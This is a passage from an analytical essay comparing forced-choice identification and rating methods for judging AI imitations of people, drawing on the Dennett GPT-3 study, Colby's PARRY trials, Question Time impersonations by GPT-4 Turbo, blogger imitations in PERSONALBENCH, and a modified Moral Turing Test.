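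The lay participants averaged 1.20 correct picks out of five (24%), when guessing would have averaged 1 (20%). If their 490 picks were independent, the margin of error would be about four percentage points, which puts their score at the edge of what guessing could plausibly produce. They also rated Dennett's answers and the machine's almost the same, with a gap of only 0.03.

Blog readers did nearly as well as experts (48% versus 51%), and with 25 experts the difference is too small to mean much. It's still surprising that specialist knowledge gave so little advantage over a good general knowledge of philosophy. Perhaps both groups relied on something else, such as how well an answer was written.

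For the two groups that knew something about Dennett, *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* gives effect sizes for both methods:

| Effect size | Picks | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 1.43 | 1.69 |
| Blog readers | 1.34 | 1.32 |

These effect sizes are values of Cohen's d. For picks, d is the average score minus the score that guessing would give, divided by the standard deviation of the scores across judges. The experts averaged about 3.1 more correct answers than guessing would give, and dividing that by their effect size of 1.43 gives a standard deviation of about 2.2. For ratings, d is the average gap between the marks for Dennett and those for the machine, divided by the standard deviation of that gap across judges.

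Cohen's d, which is a different measure from d', grows with the length of the test. If the same experts had answered 40 equally difficult questions, their effect size for picks would have risen from 1.43 to roughly 1.9, although they would have been no better at recognizing Dennett.

Within the study, however, both effect sizes come from the same questions and judges, so they can reasonably be compared, and on this evidence the two methods agree. For blog readers, the effect sizes are practically identical. For experts, the effect size is higher for ratings, but with 25 people each estimate has a standard error of around 0.3. Ratings also had an advantage because each expert gave 50 marks but made only ten picks.

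### Why the agreement proves less than it seems to

The ratings were not an independent test. Every judge had just picked one of the five answers as Dennett's, could still see all five, and was unlikely to rate another answer much higher than the one picked. Whatever led a judge to the right or wrong pick would therefore affect the ratings too, and the two methods would agree even if one of them would have done much worse alone.

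These ratings also differed from ordinary rubric ratings because the judges saw the answers together, which gave them much of the advantage of a forced choice. An independent comparison of the two methods would need raters who saw only one answer at a time, and either different judges for each method or a long gap between the two tasks.

The published averages show that the ratings reflected more than which answer each expert picked. Suppose every expert gave a 5 to the answer they picked and the same lower rating to the other four. Experts picked Dennett's answer 51% of the time and any given machine answer about 12% of the time. For the machine answers to average 2.34, as they did, the lower rating would have to be about 2, and Dennett's answers would then average about 3.5. They actually averaged 3.73. If the picked answers got less than a 5, the predicted average for Dennett's answers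 would be even further below 3.73.

So experts who didn't pick Dennett's answer must still have tended to rate it above the other answers they rejected. It was presumably the second choice for many of them. A pick records only which answer came first, which is a good reason to collect ratings too, even from the same people on the same screen.

The AUC for the ratings would be useful because it could be compared directly with the 77% from the picks. Calculating it exactly requires the raw marks, since it depends on how much they varied as well as on their averages. If the marks had a standard deviation of 1.15 for both kinds of answer, the experts' gap of 1.39 would give an AUC of about 0.80. A standard deviation of 0.9 would raise that to 0.86, and one of 1.4 would lower it to 0.76. All three are fairly close to the result from the picks.

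A separate ROC curve for each question would also require the individual marks, 25 for Dennett's answer and 100 for the machine's. The paper reports the experts' success on six of the ten questions and puts the rest of the results in a repository on the Open Science Framework, a public site for research data. Even with every mark, a curve for one question would be imprecise, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way at an AUC of 0.80.

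### Where the experts went wrong

The experts averaged 51%, but their accuracy varied widely between questions. On the hardest question, 20% picked Dennett's answer, which is no better than guessing. On the easiest, 80% did, as many as the team had predicted for the whole test.

The question about David Chalmers was the second easiest. Dennett's own reply referred to colleagues as "Dave" and "Jerry". One reader who took the quiz worked out that the real Dennett uses first names for people he knows, whereas a model trained on his books would use surnames. This is good evidence of who wrote the answer, and a judge could rely on it without reading further, but it doesn't show whether the model captured Dennett's opinion of Chalmers. The names would not affect a rating of fidelity to Dennett's views, as long as the rater ignored them.

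The hardest question was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether things like chess computers have beliefs only as a convenient fiction. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still the old-fashioned way, to "have a baby". Five experts picked his answer. Eleven picked a machine answer that said some existing robots already have beliefs and desires, and mentioned the work of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT. Eight picked another machine answer, which said that a chess computer's internal representations are as much a fiction as anything else we might invent to explain its behaviour. (This was one of the answers that Schwitzgebel had cut at the wrong length, leaving it too long.) Of the other two machine answers, one got one vote and the other got none.

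A success rate of 20% converts to a d' of 0, but these judges could plainly tell the answers apart, since 19 of the 25 chose one of two machine answers and almost nobody chose the other two. The judges had a definite idea of what Dennett would say, and his actual answer didn't fit it.

*DigiDan's "Mistake"* explains that they had good reason for that idea. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was perhaps best known for the view that a thing has beliefs if we can effectively predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and assuming it acts rationally. He explicitly included chess computers, and he also liked to mention Brooks's robots. He became much more sceptical about AI late in life, but only a small part of his writing reflects that change. Dennett later told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence to his reply, because he still thought of chess computers as agents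 of a very limited sort.

Schwitzgebel's explanation is that a replica is a snapshot, or an average, of what a person produced over time. A reader suggested giving recent texts more weight in training. Schwitzgebel thought this should be possible, but that the model could become strange or unstable if it relied on too few texts.

Rating the answers one at a time would probably not have helped here, because an expert who remembers the Dennett of the 1980s would give the Brooks answer a high mark with or without another answer beside it. The test exposed the problem because it included Dennett's real answer. If experts had rated only machine answers, the team would have seen a high mark for the Brooks answer and no sign that Dennett himself disagreed with it by then.

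On free will, too, more experts chose one of the machine's answers than chose Dennett's. Dennett argued that anyone who can ask for reasons and weigh them already has free will. He asked whether that isn't a freedom you'd hate to lose and added, "We'd have to institutionalize you." Eleven experts chose a machine answer that began "That's a huge and complex question" and went on to describe different types of freedom, including freedom from physical constraint. Schwitzgebel calls this a standard talking point of compatibilists. Dennett was a prominent member of this group of philosophers, who hold that free will can exist even if every event has a cause.

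This error seems harder to excuse than the one about robots. The machine's answer leaves out whether we have free will. It only draws a distinction that any compatibilist might draw, like the imitation in section one that called the choice between cities "a tough one". Dennett takes a position and argues for it in three sentences. Experts who looked for an argument would have picked correctly, but many seem to have looked for the answer that sounded most like the position they associated with him.

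Readers disagreed about whether Dennett's wit marked an answer as his or the machine's. For one, the line about having a baby was clever enough to settle the matter. Another thought the same line looked like something "tacked on by a computer glitch". A third, who knew GPT-3's habits well, mistook the remark about institutionalizing people for one of the model's typical shifts to a related topic, and so ruled out the right answer. One reader who scored eight out of ten suggested that it had helped to rule out every answer containing "I think". Plenty of the evidence in this test was about how GPT-3 writes and had little to do with Dennett.

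Picking and rating can also call for opposite responses to the same answer. One of the machine's replies on free will included the claim that Dennett was working on *Freedom Evolves*, a book published in 2003, and that it would appear the following year. In the comments on *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022), the post that recruited the blog readers, one participant pointed out that Dennett could not have given this answer in 2022, but that it was exactly like something he might have said, "because he probably did say it in 2002 or so". A knowledgeable judge would rule the answer out when picking Dennett's but could reasonably rate it a 5. Schwitzgebel accepted the point. Adding "today" to the rating question would have fixed the problem.

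Experts gave low ratings to some machine answers whose claims Dennett would have rejected. Dennett himself said in Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher* that most of the machine answers were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got nothing about his views right, and that a few of the best said something he would "sign on to without further ado".

The machine answers that Dennett agreed with complicate the scoring, because an expert who picked one was still right about what he thought. If Dennett had marked whether he agreed with each of the 40 machine answers, the team could have counted how many of the experts' wrong picks were answers he agreed with. They could also have checked whether the experts' ratings depended on his agreement with an answer or only on how much it sounded like him.

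Looking back in 2025, Schwitzgebel thought the model had captured Dennett's content better than his style, and lacked the wit and sparkle of his prose. If so, it did nearly the opposite of a shallow imitation, which would copy style better than content. However, the model had an advantage because the questions covered free will, consciousness and God, which Dennett had written about for decades. The experts could also judge his views on these topics from memory.

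Schwitzgebel insisted that this was not a Turing test, because the judges saw single answers and could not ask follow-up questions. He had no doubt that experts who could talk to the model at length would soon have realized it wasn't Dennett. The results also cover only one philosopher, one model and ten questions. Allowing for differences between experts, their true average on these questions probably lies between 42% and 60%. Ten other questions, with more like the one about robots or more like the one about Chalmers, could easily have moved the average outside that range.

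### Later attempts with philosophers and other writers

Nobody can repeat the test with the same model, because the team deleted it after Dennett's death, as they had agreed with him (Karpus and Strasser, 2025, *Persons and their Digital Replicas*). There seems to be no comparable study of another philosopher with a newer model. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, still relies on the GPT-3 result in its discussion of whether experts can recognize machine-written philosophy.

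One of the newer models of philosophers is e-Schwitz, a replica of Schwitzgebel built by his student Bhavya Sharma. Sharma argues that such replicas have to trade fidelity against novelty, and compares the problem to recommending restaurants. A list of someone's usual places is accurate but useless, while a random list is new but has nothing to do with the person. A builder can choose a point in between, so the same model could test well or badly depending on that setting, and a high fidelity score might only mean that the builder had favored fidelity over novelty.

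*Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) tests survey answers instead of prose. Language models impersonate individual physicists and philosophers of science and answer a questionnaire. This removes style from the test, but because the answers are compared with human answers across whole populations, a model can get every individual wrong and still match the group. The paper warns that models' answers mostly lag behind current thinking because they reflect the views in their training texts, and suggests that retrieval or fine-tuning might reduce the lag. Dennett's robots are an example of that lag in one person.

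*Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a study by Shi and Haupt (2026) in which simulated philosophers' answers to different questions correlated too strongly, so one position made the others too easy to predict. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model further on pairs of better and worse answers, only partly solved the problem. Judges who pick out the real answer or rate single answers would miss this fault, because each answer can be plausible for the person. They would have to see many answers together to notice that the simulated philosopher, unlike Dennett, never holds an unexpected combination of views.

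Two studies have also compared a model's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column "The Ethicist", but neither tested whether the model could say what Appiah would say. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) had judges rate the usefulness of his and GPT-4's advice on published dilemmas. According to Knowledge at Wharton, they gave the model one sample of Appiah's writing so that style would not reveal the source, and their judges included 18 ethics experts, among them four pastors and a rabbi. In a later study that Scientific American describes, 900 people rated advice from GPT-4o as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

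In the closest recent counterpart to the Dennett test, *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, the political columnist Hanania wrote two short articles in 2026 and had Claude Opus 4.7 and ChatGPT each write a version of both. Readers then tried to pick the real article from the three versions. For an article about a Senate candidate, 67% of 613 people picked correctly. For an article about housing policy and economic growth, 47% of 592 people did, while 38% chose Claude's version and 16% chose ChatGPT's.

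In a three-choice test, these results correspond to d' values of about 1.1 and 0.45, equivalent to 79% and 63% correct in a two-choice test. Readers were therefore about as sensitive on one article as the Dennett experts were with GPT-3, and much less sensitive on the other. The conversion is approximate because it assumes that the two foils were equally convincing, and on housing they were not. Of the people who chose either Hanania's article or Claude's, 55% chose Hanania's. Hanania did not collect ratings, so his results can't be used to compare discrimination tests with ratings.

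The prompts also told the models what to argue, down to the comparisons to make, so the articles differed mainly in style and small additions. Many readers still judged by the opinions expressed. Some recognized the real article about the candidate from an aside that they thought no chatbot would write. In the housing article, Claude had added a passage of its own about El Salvador and its president, Nayib Bukele, subjects Hanania has written about. Of the 32 readers who mentioned either when explaining their choice, 22 had picked the wrong article.

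## Why did ratings find differences that identification missed in the PARRY trials?

The Dennett experts' picks and ratings largely agreed. Fifty years earlier, the same two methods had given different results for PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and colleagues built at Stanford University to play a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview. Psychiatrists asked which of two transcripts came from the program did no better than guessing. Other psychiatrists, who rated the replies for traits such as mistrust, found clear differences between the program and the patients.

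PARRY's character is a hypothetical man, and the team wanted him to resemble a type of patient rather than a specific person. Judges therefore had no individual target to compare him with and could ask only whether a paranoid patient might talk like this.

In *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*, Colby and Hilf (1972) describe how PARRY searched each message for signs that the interviewer meant harm. "You belong in a hospital" counted as an attempt to subjugate the patient and raised a variable called anger, while a physical threat raised fear. A third variable, mistrust, depended on the other two, and all three fell when the interviewer was friendly or neutral. PARRY then chose a reply from lists of sentences the team had written in advance. A strong version had delusions about the Mafia, and a weak version only hinted at suspicion.

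### Eight interviewers and three patients

*Validation* (1974), a draft chapter of Colby's book on PARRY, describes how the team gathered the transcripts. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed the program and a paranoid patient by teletype, without knowing that either might be a program. A team member corrected spelling mistakes in the psychiatrists' messages before PARRY received them, because it could mishandle messages with small errors. Only three patients took part, and one man gave six of the eight patient interviews.

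The interviewers scored each reply for paranoia from 0 to 9, and 33 other psychiatrists did the same from transcripts. Those 33 also read an interview with a patient who wasn't paranoid and gave it almost all 0s, so they weren't calling every patient interviewed by teletype paranoid. In the final scores, 15 judges rated PARRY as more paranoid than the paranoid patient, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid, and six rated them equally. *Validation* treats this as evidence of a successful simulation.

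However, the strong version seemed more paranoid than the patients and the weak version less, and combining them hid both errors. The team also calculated a Mann-Whitney score for each judge, which was positive if PARRY's replies tended to get higher marks than the patient's. These scores averaged almost exactly 0, but their standard deviation was 1.68, rather than the 1 expected if the judges had seen no difference. *Validation* attributes the extra spread mainly to the contrast between the two versions. So a rating can also miss differences if it covers a single broad quality and researchers average over opposite errors.

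### The machine-question

Colby and Hilf mailed 100 psychiatrists pairs of interview transcripts, one with PARRY and one with a patient, both by the same interviewer. They asked "Which is the patient and which is the computer?", which they called the machine-question. Of the 41 psychiatrists who replied, 21 were right. Since psychiatrists might know too little about computers, Colby and Hilf also asked 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society of computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right.

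The psychiatrists were correct in 21 of 41 verdicts, which gives a d' of about 0.04 by the two-choice formula. The 95% interval for their success rate runs from 36% to 66.5%, so d' could be as high as 0.6, a modest but useful ability to spot the program. Adding the computer scientists gives 53 correct out of 108 and lowers the upper limit to about 59%, or a d' of 0.3. That limit is probably too low, because it treats the verdicts as independent when all of them concerned the same few interviews with the same three patients.

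It's also unclear what kind of expert should answer the machine-question. *Validation* criticizes Turing's original game, in which a man or a computer pretends to be a woman, partly because nobody is an expert judge of "womanliness". Similarly, psychiatrists know how patients talk and computer scientists know what programs can do, but hardly anyone in 1972 had experience telling patients from programs. Colby and Hilf suggest that the ideal judges might be people trained in both fields.

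### The dimension-question

Colby and Hilf then mailed pairs of transcripts to another 400 psychiatrists and asked what they called the dimension-question: how much of a given quality does each reply show? Colby and Hilf (1973), in *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, report average marks from 0 to 9 on twelve dimensions. Each psychiatrist rated every reply on four of them, and about 40 people rated each dimension. Seven dimensions showed a statistically significant difference:

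| Dimension | PARRY's average minus the patients' | Raters expected to see the difference in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistrust | +2.1 | 83% |
| Linguistic noncomprehension | +1.5 | 79% |
| Delusions | −1.6 | 78% |
| Anger | +0.9 | 76% |
| Suspiciousness | +1.5 | 74% |
| Thought disorder | +1.5 | 71% |
| Bizarreness | +1.2 | 69% |

The last column is calculated from the published test statistics. It assumes that the gap between PARRY's ratings and the patient's followed a bell curve across raters. About 83% of raters would have correctly identified the program if they had known it was the more mistrustful interviewee and had relied on their own marks for mistrust.

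With twelve comparisons, one or two might look significant by luck, but seven results this strong could not. They also form a pattern in which PARRY exaggerated the mood of paranoia but had too little of its content. It was angrier, more mistrustful and more suspicious than the patients, yet it expressed fewer delusions. One patient told his interviewer that the Hell's Angels had a contract out for his death, that he had confided in the wrong friend, and that he wanted "a war with guns and knives". In the sample transcript from PARRY, Harold Smith complains of people staring at him, crooked gambling at a racetrack and gangsters with too much power, but says almost nothing about what anyone has done to him.

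A very high rating for mistrust might suit a paranoid character, so PARRY's rating alone couldn't show whether it was too mistrustful. The same people also rated real patients on the same scale, and comparing the ratings showed Colby and Hilf that PARRY seemed more mistrustful than the patients.

The other five dimensions were organic brain syndrome (mental impairment from physical damage or disease), fear, ideas of reference (taking ordinary events to be about oneself), depression and mania. A match on these doesn't necessarily mean that PARRY got them right. According to *Validation*, the raters' agreement on depression and mania was not statistically significant, so their ratings were unlikely to reveal a difference on those two dimensions.

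### A program that ignored the questions

The strongest evidence against the machine-question came from RANDOM-PARRY, a program that Colby and Hilf deliberately made bad. It used PARRY's sentences but chose among them at random, whatever the interviewer had typed. Two psychiatrists interviewed it. Colby and Hilf paired each transcript with a patient's, sent the pairs to 200 other psychiatrists, and asked them both the machine-question and the dimension-question.

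Of the 69 people who answered the machine-question, 34 (49%) were right. (The published 95% interval of 39% to 63% fits 35 correct answers; for 34 it should be about 37% to 61%.) A program whose replies did not depend on the conversation did as well on this test as one designed to follow it. Colby and Hilf (1975), in *Multidimensional Evaluation of a Simulation of Paranoid Thought Processes*, conclude that the test is "weak and nonchallenging".

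The ratings exposed RANDOM-PARRY easily. About 25 psychiatrists rated it on each of four dimensions:

| Dimension | PARRY minus patients | RANDOM-PARRY minus patients | Did the two programs' marks differ significantly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought disorder | +1.5 | +3.0 | Yes |
| Bizarreness | +1.2 | +2.5 | Yes |
| Linguistic noncomprehension | +1.5 | +2.3 | No |
| Organic brain syndrome | +0.3 | +0.3 | No |

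The same conversion implies that about 95% of the raters rated RANDOM-PARRY higher than the patient on thought disorder. Yet psychiatrists from the same group split almost evenly when the team asked them which was the machine.

The table shows weaker results for PARRY than Colby and Hilf's summary suggests. They say that PARRY fell between the random program and the patients on the first three dimensions, and did significantly better than the random program. This is true of thought disorder and bizarreness. But on linguistic noncomprehension, which should have been the easiest dimension on which to beat a program that ignored every question, PARRY's advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Even random replies matched the patients on organic brain syndrome, so PARRY's match there doesn't count in its favor, although *Validation* concludes that this dimension needs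 no modification.

*Ten Criticisms of PARRY* (Colby, 1974) also understates the difference between PARRY and the patients. It gives average ratings for thought disorder of 5.94 for the random program, 3.78 for PARRY and 2.99 for patients, which suggests a gap of 0.79. But the 2.99 comes from the people who rated the random program. The people who rated PARRY gave the patients 2.29, so the gap within that group's ratings was 1.49.

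### Why the judges couldn't use what they noticed

The ratings collected more data, which must have helped but can't account for the whole difference. Each identifier gave one verdict, while a rater who scored the sample pair of transcripts on four dimensions gave about 120 marks, and averaging them would have removed much of the random error. But the identifiers could read the same replies before deciding, and the identification test had about as many psychiatrists as there were raters for each dimension. If they had relied on any of the seven differences in the right direction, their expected success rate would have been at least 69%, which is above the upper limit of their interval. For the random program, they could have expected to reach 95%, but they were right 49% of the time.

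A better explanation is that the judges did not know whether the oddities they noticed indicated a program or a patient. Incoherence usually suggests a machine, but it is a poor clue when the alternative is a disturbed patient. One psychiatrist, interviewing the strong version of PARRY without knowing it was a program, asked whether the patient had been actively trying to avoid the underworld. PARRY answered, "No one has any power over gangsters." The psychiatrist noticed that this didn't follow and suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. When PARRY asked what information the psychiatrist had on the underworld, the psychiatrist called the evasion "pretty characteristic" of paranoia.

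The real patients could be just as hard to follow. One said that "the number one guy" always had four and five letters in his last name, and his interviewer took this as a sign of a delusional system. A judge reading both transcripts would find odd replies in each. Some judges may have taken the odder interviewee for the computer and others for the patient, so their verdicts would cancel out. This resembles the hardest Dennett question, where the experts performed at chance although they clearly saw differences between the answers.

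Colby explains this slightly differently, saying that nobody had worked out what counts as human behaviour over a teletype, so "almost anything is accepted as being human". That would explain a failure in a yes/no test, but it doesn't quite explain one in a forced choice. The judges lacked an agreed idea of which differences mattered.

With the dimension-question, raters knew what to look for, and the researchers made the comparison with real patients. But a question that asked judges to choose could have been just as specific. If Colby and Hilf had asked "Which of these two patients has the more disordered thoughts?", nearly everyone would probably have chosen RANDOM-PARRY. Tasters likewise do better when asked for the strongest sample than when asked for the odd one out. The trials are therefore much stronger evidence for asking a specific question than for using scores instead of choices.

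The PARRY trials are an imperfect guide to models of individuals. A friend who knows that the person being modeled loves big cities can count a reply that contradicts this against the model. The psychiatrists had only a diagnosis, which could fit many different people. To a lesser extent, judges can also excuse a model of someone known to be evasive or erratic, because they can attribute its failures to that person's character.

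### Finding out what to fix

Colby cared about this difference mainly because he wanted to improve the program. A builder can't work out what to fix from learning that 51% of judges spotted the machine, and even a 90% success rate would help little unless someone found out how the judges had done it. The ratings pointed to a specific weakness, PARRY's poor understanding of language. Researchers still score imitations one dimension at a time to find such weaknesses, now often with AI judges.

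The team then tested a newer version of PARRY. Colby reports that on a scale of linguistic comprehension, where higher is better, psychiatrists and graduate students gave the old version 5.25, the new one 5.48 and the patients 7.42. The improvement was statistically significant but closed only about a tenth of the gap. Asking judges to identify the machine could not have detected it, since they had already performed at chance with the old version and even with random replies.

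A dimensional test can find faults only in the qualities that judges rate, though. All twelve of Colby and Hilf's dimensions were qualities that psychiatrists commonly use to assess patients. None covered whether Harold Smith had a consistent life story or knew ordinary facts about the world. Colby accepted that PARRY did reasonably well at being paranoid and a patient but failed at being a person, because it knew too little.

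### When psychiatrists asked the questions themselves

That weakness should be easier to expose in conversation than in a transcript. The interviewers in the original trials had no reason to look for it, because Colby and Hilf had not told them about the simulation, to avoid "irrelevant questions". Colby and Hilf admitted that the 1971 model would fail if judges expert in both psychiatry and computing interviewed it. A year later they thought a large study of this kind would take too much effort for what it would reveal.

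Heiser, Colby, Faught and Parkison tested a later version of PARRY in an interview study, published in 1979 as *Can psychiatrists distinguish a computer simulation of paranoia from the real thing?* Psychiatrists interviewed the program and patients by teletype and did no better than chance at telling them apart. The study was too small for this result to prove much. If ten psychiatrists gave one verdict each and five were right, the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, which allows a d' of more than 1. The paper's subtitle refers to the limitations of such tests as measures of a simulation's adequacy, so Heiser and his colleagues did not treat a pass as proof of a good model.

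Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, had already mocked the choice of patient. In a 1974 letter to *Communications of the ACM*, he announced a program that simulated an autistic child by not responding at all. The joke relies on a crude picture of autism, but he was right that a program can pass more easily when judges expect less from the human. This objection applies to the later interviews as much as to the transcripts.

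## Why do raters sometimes score the imitation above the real person?

PARRY's high marks for mistrust counted against it only because Colby and Hilf had also collected marks for real patients, which were lower. Most rubric ratings don't include the real person, so a higher mark is treated as a better result. When researchers do ask raters to score the person's real answers too, the imitation sometimes scores higher.

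### Panellists who seemed less authentic than their imitations

*Question Time* is a BBC television programme on which an audience questions a panel of politicians, journalists and other public figures. Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can impersonate politicians and other public figures*, took 520 replies by 112 panellists and had GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, answer the same questions while impersonating the same people. The prompt contained only the question, the first paragraph of the panellist's Wikipedia article, and a request for about 200 words in a conversational tone.

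The team recruited 948 British adults, told them the replies came from *Question Time*, and didn't mention AI. One group saw a single reply with the speaker's name and rated its coherence, its relevance to the question, and its authenticity, meaning how likely it was that the speaker had really said it in a debate. On a scale from 1 to 5, the real replies averaged 3.47 for authenticity and the imitations averaged 3.95.

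Another group saw the real reply and the imitation side by side and marked which was more authentic, and by how much. They also favoured the imitation, but less strongly. Herbold and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.66 for replies rated one at a time and 0.22 for pairs.

Those two numbers can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. The 0.66 is relative to the spread of the ratings, as usual. The 0.22 is relative to the spread of the differences between two replies, which is √2 times as large, as in a two-choice test. Multiplying the 0.22 by √2 puts it on the d' scale.

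| Authenticity | Reported effect size | d' | AUC | Pairs in which the imitation comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reply at a time | 0.66 | −0.66 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Side by side | 0.22 | −0.31 | 0.41 | 59% |

The comparison therefore removed about half of the reversal. The journal version of the study, *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* (2026), reports a similar result. Instead of the effect sizes, it gives rank correlations of 0.55 and 0.28 for the two conditions, based on paired differences.

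Each score in the study is also the average of two people's ratings, which makes the reversal look stronger than it was for any one rater. The two raters agreed only modestly (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that reaches 1 when raters agree perfectly, was at most 0.55). After allowing for that, a single rater's d' is still negative, probably around −0.5 for single replies and −0.25 for pairs.

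The raters did consider who was supposed to be speaking. A third group saw single replies with the speaker's Wikipedia paragraph, but for some replies the team had swapped in another panellist's name and biography. Real replies credited to the wrong person scored lower than those credited to the right one, with an effect size of 0.46, which corresponds to ranking about 63% of pairs correctly. So the public had some idea of what each panellist would say, and still found GPT-4 Turbo's replies more convincing than the panellists' own.

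In this group the advantage of the imitations fell to 0.28, although letting raters read the same paragraph that the model had worked from might have been expected to raise it. The team had also asked the first group, but not the third, about coherence and relevance. Either change could have shrunk the reversal.

The texts were easy to tell apart. An existing program for detecting AI writing sorted them into real and imitated with 89% accuracy, which implies a d' of about 2.5 if it did equally well on both kinds. The panellists often said "I think", a phrase that hardly ever appeared in the imitations. The imitations had a more varied vocabulary and more abstract nouns, and they repeated words from the question, quite often all of them. Readers might have noticed these differences if they had been looking for a machine, but they had no reason to.

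### Bloggers who didn't match their own traits

Sawant (2026), in *PERSONALBENCH*, found a reversal with an AI judge that had read ten of the target's own posts. The targets were 50 bloggers from an archive covering 1999 to 2004. A model summarized some of their posts in one or two neutral sentences each, and Qwen 3, an open-weight Chinese model, then wrote new posts from the summaries under four conditions: with no information about the blogger, with five sample posts, with a written profile of the blogger's style, and with sample posts plus statistics and examples of other bloggers to avoid.

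GLM-4, a model from a different developer, judged the results. For a trait score, it read the ten posts, listed five distinctive features of the blogger's style as yes/no questions, and later checked each new text against the list. For a same-author verdict, it compared the new text with one real post and said whether the same person could have written both. Sawant also measured similarity with LUAR, a program trained on Reddit posts to recognize when two texts share an author. All three measures were applied to real posts by the blogger and by other bloggers as well:

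| Who wrote the text | Traits present | "Same author" verdicts | LUAR similarity to the blogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blogger | 43% | 30% | 0.756 |
| Another blogger | 39% | 7% | 0.626 |
| Qwen 3 with a style profile | 54% | 29% | 0.502 |
| Qwen 3 with sample posts | 43% | 31% | 0.508 |
| Qwen 3 with samples and contrasts | 45% | 36% | 0.494 |
| Qwen 3 with no information | 38% | 22% | 0.484 |

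The posts written from a style profile showed 54% of the blogger's listed traits, compared with 43% for the blogger's own posts. But every kind of imitation was further from the blogger than other bloggers were, as measured by LUAR.

The same-author verdicts work like a yes/no test, so they convert directly to d'. Against another blogger's posts:

d' = z(0.30) − z(0.07) = −0.524 + 1.476 = 0.95

Against the most successful imitation:

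d' = z(0.30) − z(0.36) = −0.524 + 0.358 = −0.17

GLM-4 could therefore tell one blogger from another to a useful degree, but couldn't do so at all when the other text came from Qwen 3. The negative sign is less certain, because the 36% has a margin of error of eight points either way, a range that includes 30%. The safe conclusion is that the judge couldn't tell the blogger from the imitation. The reversal in trait scores is larger and easier to believe.

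Even when Qwen 3 had no information about the blogger, GLM-4 gave its posts a "same author" verdict 22% of the time, three times as often as it did for real posts by someone else. A likely reason is that Qwen 3 wrote from a summary of one of the blogger's posts, so its text shared a topic with the post GLM-4 had for comparison, while a stranger's post presumably didn't. GLM-4 had instructions to ignore topic, but topic may still have affected its verdicts.

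Sawant traces the trait reversal to circularity. One model wrote the style profile by reading a blogger's posts and describing features such as tone, vocabulary, sentence structure and quirks. Another model wrote the rubric by reading the blogger's posts and picking out features under similar headings. Both prompts begin by telling the model to act as a forensic linguist. Qwen 3 then followed the profile closely, and GLM-4 checked for the kind of features that profiles contain, so a high score shows that Qwen 3 can follow a description. Using a judge from another developer is a common precaution against models favouring their own writing, but it doesn't help here because both models pick out similar features.

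Bloggers don't write from a profile, so any one post will show only some of the habits a reader would list, along with some that aren't on the list. One blogger's post looking back at the previous year consisted mostly of links to old entries. The imitation written from the style profile opened with "Cheers!!!" and reflected on how much can change in a short time. It has the chatty tone but lacks the list of links, and raters couldn't have penalized that under the rubric because Sawant's instructions excluded link patterns from the traits.

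The trait list would be a poor measure of fidelity even if no model had ever seen a profile. Other bloggers' posts showed 39% of the traits, only four points fewer than the blogger's own, and a gap that small could be chance. The list was also unstable. Sawant had GLM-4 draw it up three times for each of ten bloggers, and the overlap between lists averaged 0.22 on a scale where identical lists score 1. Two lists of five traits with that overlap have fewer than two in common.

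LUAR did much better on real posts, separating same-author pairs from different-author pairs with an AUC of 0.96 when given five posts on each side. Its results on the imitations need some caution because its training included no AI writing, and posts written to order from a summary differ in format from posts people chose to write. LUAR could still identify which blogger an imitation was aimed at when it compared imitations with one another (AUC 0.92). So Qwen 3 did adjust its style to each blogger, but its own style was stronger than any of the adjustments.

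### Preferred, and then identified

*Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) studied the quality of moral reasoning rather than the imitation of a named person. It is useful here because the same people answered two questions about the same texts.

The participants, 286 American adults, read ten pairs of short explanations of why something was or wasn't wrong, such as robbing a passer-by at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 had written one explanation in each pair and a student the other. The student explanations had been chosen as the best from a class of 68. Without mentioning AI, the team asked ten questions about which author seemed more intelligent, more virtuous, more trustworthy and so on. People favored GPT-4 on seven of the questions, and there was no reliable difference on the other three, which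 included compassion. GPT-4's biggest lead was for intelligence, where people chose it in about three more of the ten pairs than they chose the student.

The team then told participants that a computer had written one explanation in each pair and asked them to identify it. Success rates for the ten pairs ranged from 58% to 82% and averaged 71%, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.78. The paper also reports that 80.1% of participants were right more than half the time, a figure that is easy to mistake for the success rate.

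Both questions asked people to choose between two texts on the same screen, so the format can't explain why GPT-4 won on quality but failed to pass as human. The participants could see a difference between the texts, which counted in GPT-4's favor when they judged quality and against it when they judged which text was human. In the PARRY trials, by contrast, judges saw oddities in both transcripts and didn't know whether these were signs of a person or a program. By 2023 or so, people had an idea of how a chatbot writes.

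Aharoni and colleagues suggest that people may have recognized GPT-4 by the high quality of its reasoning. Their results count somewhat against this. People preferred GPT-4 more strongly on serious wrongs, such as the robbery, than on breaches of convention, such as the T-shirt. If quality had been the main clue, people should have identified GPT-4 more accurately in the serious cases, but they did slightly worse, at 70% against 73%.

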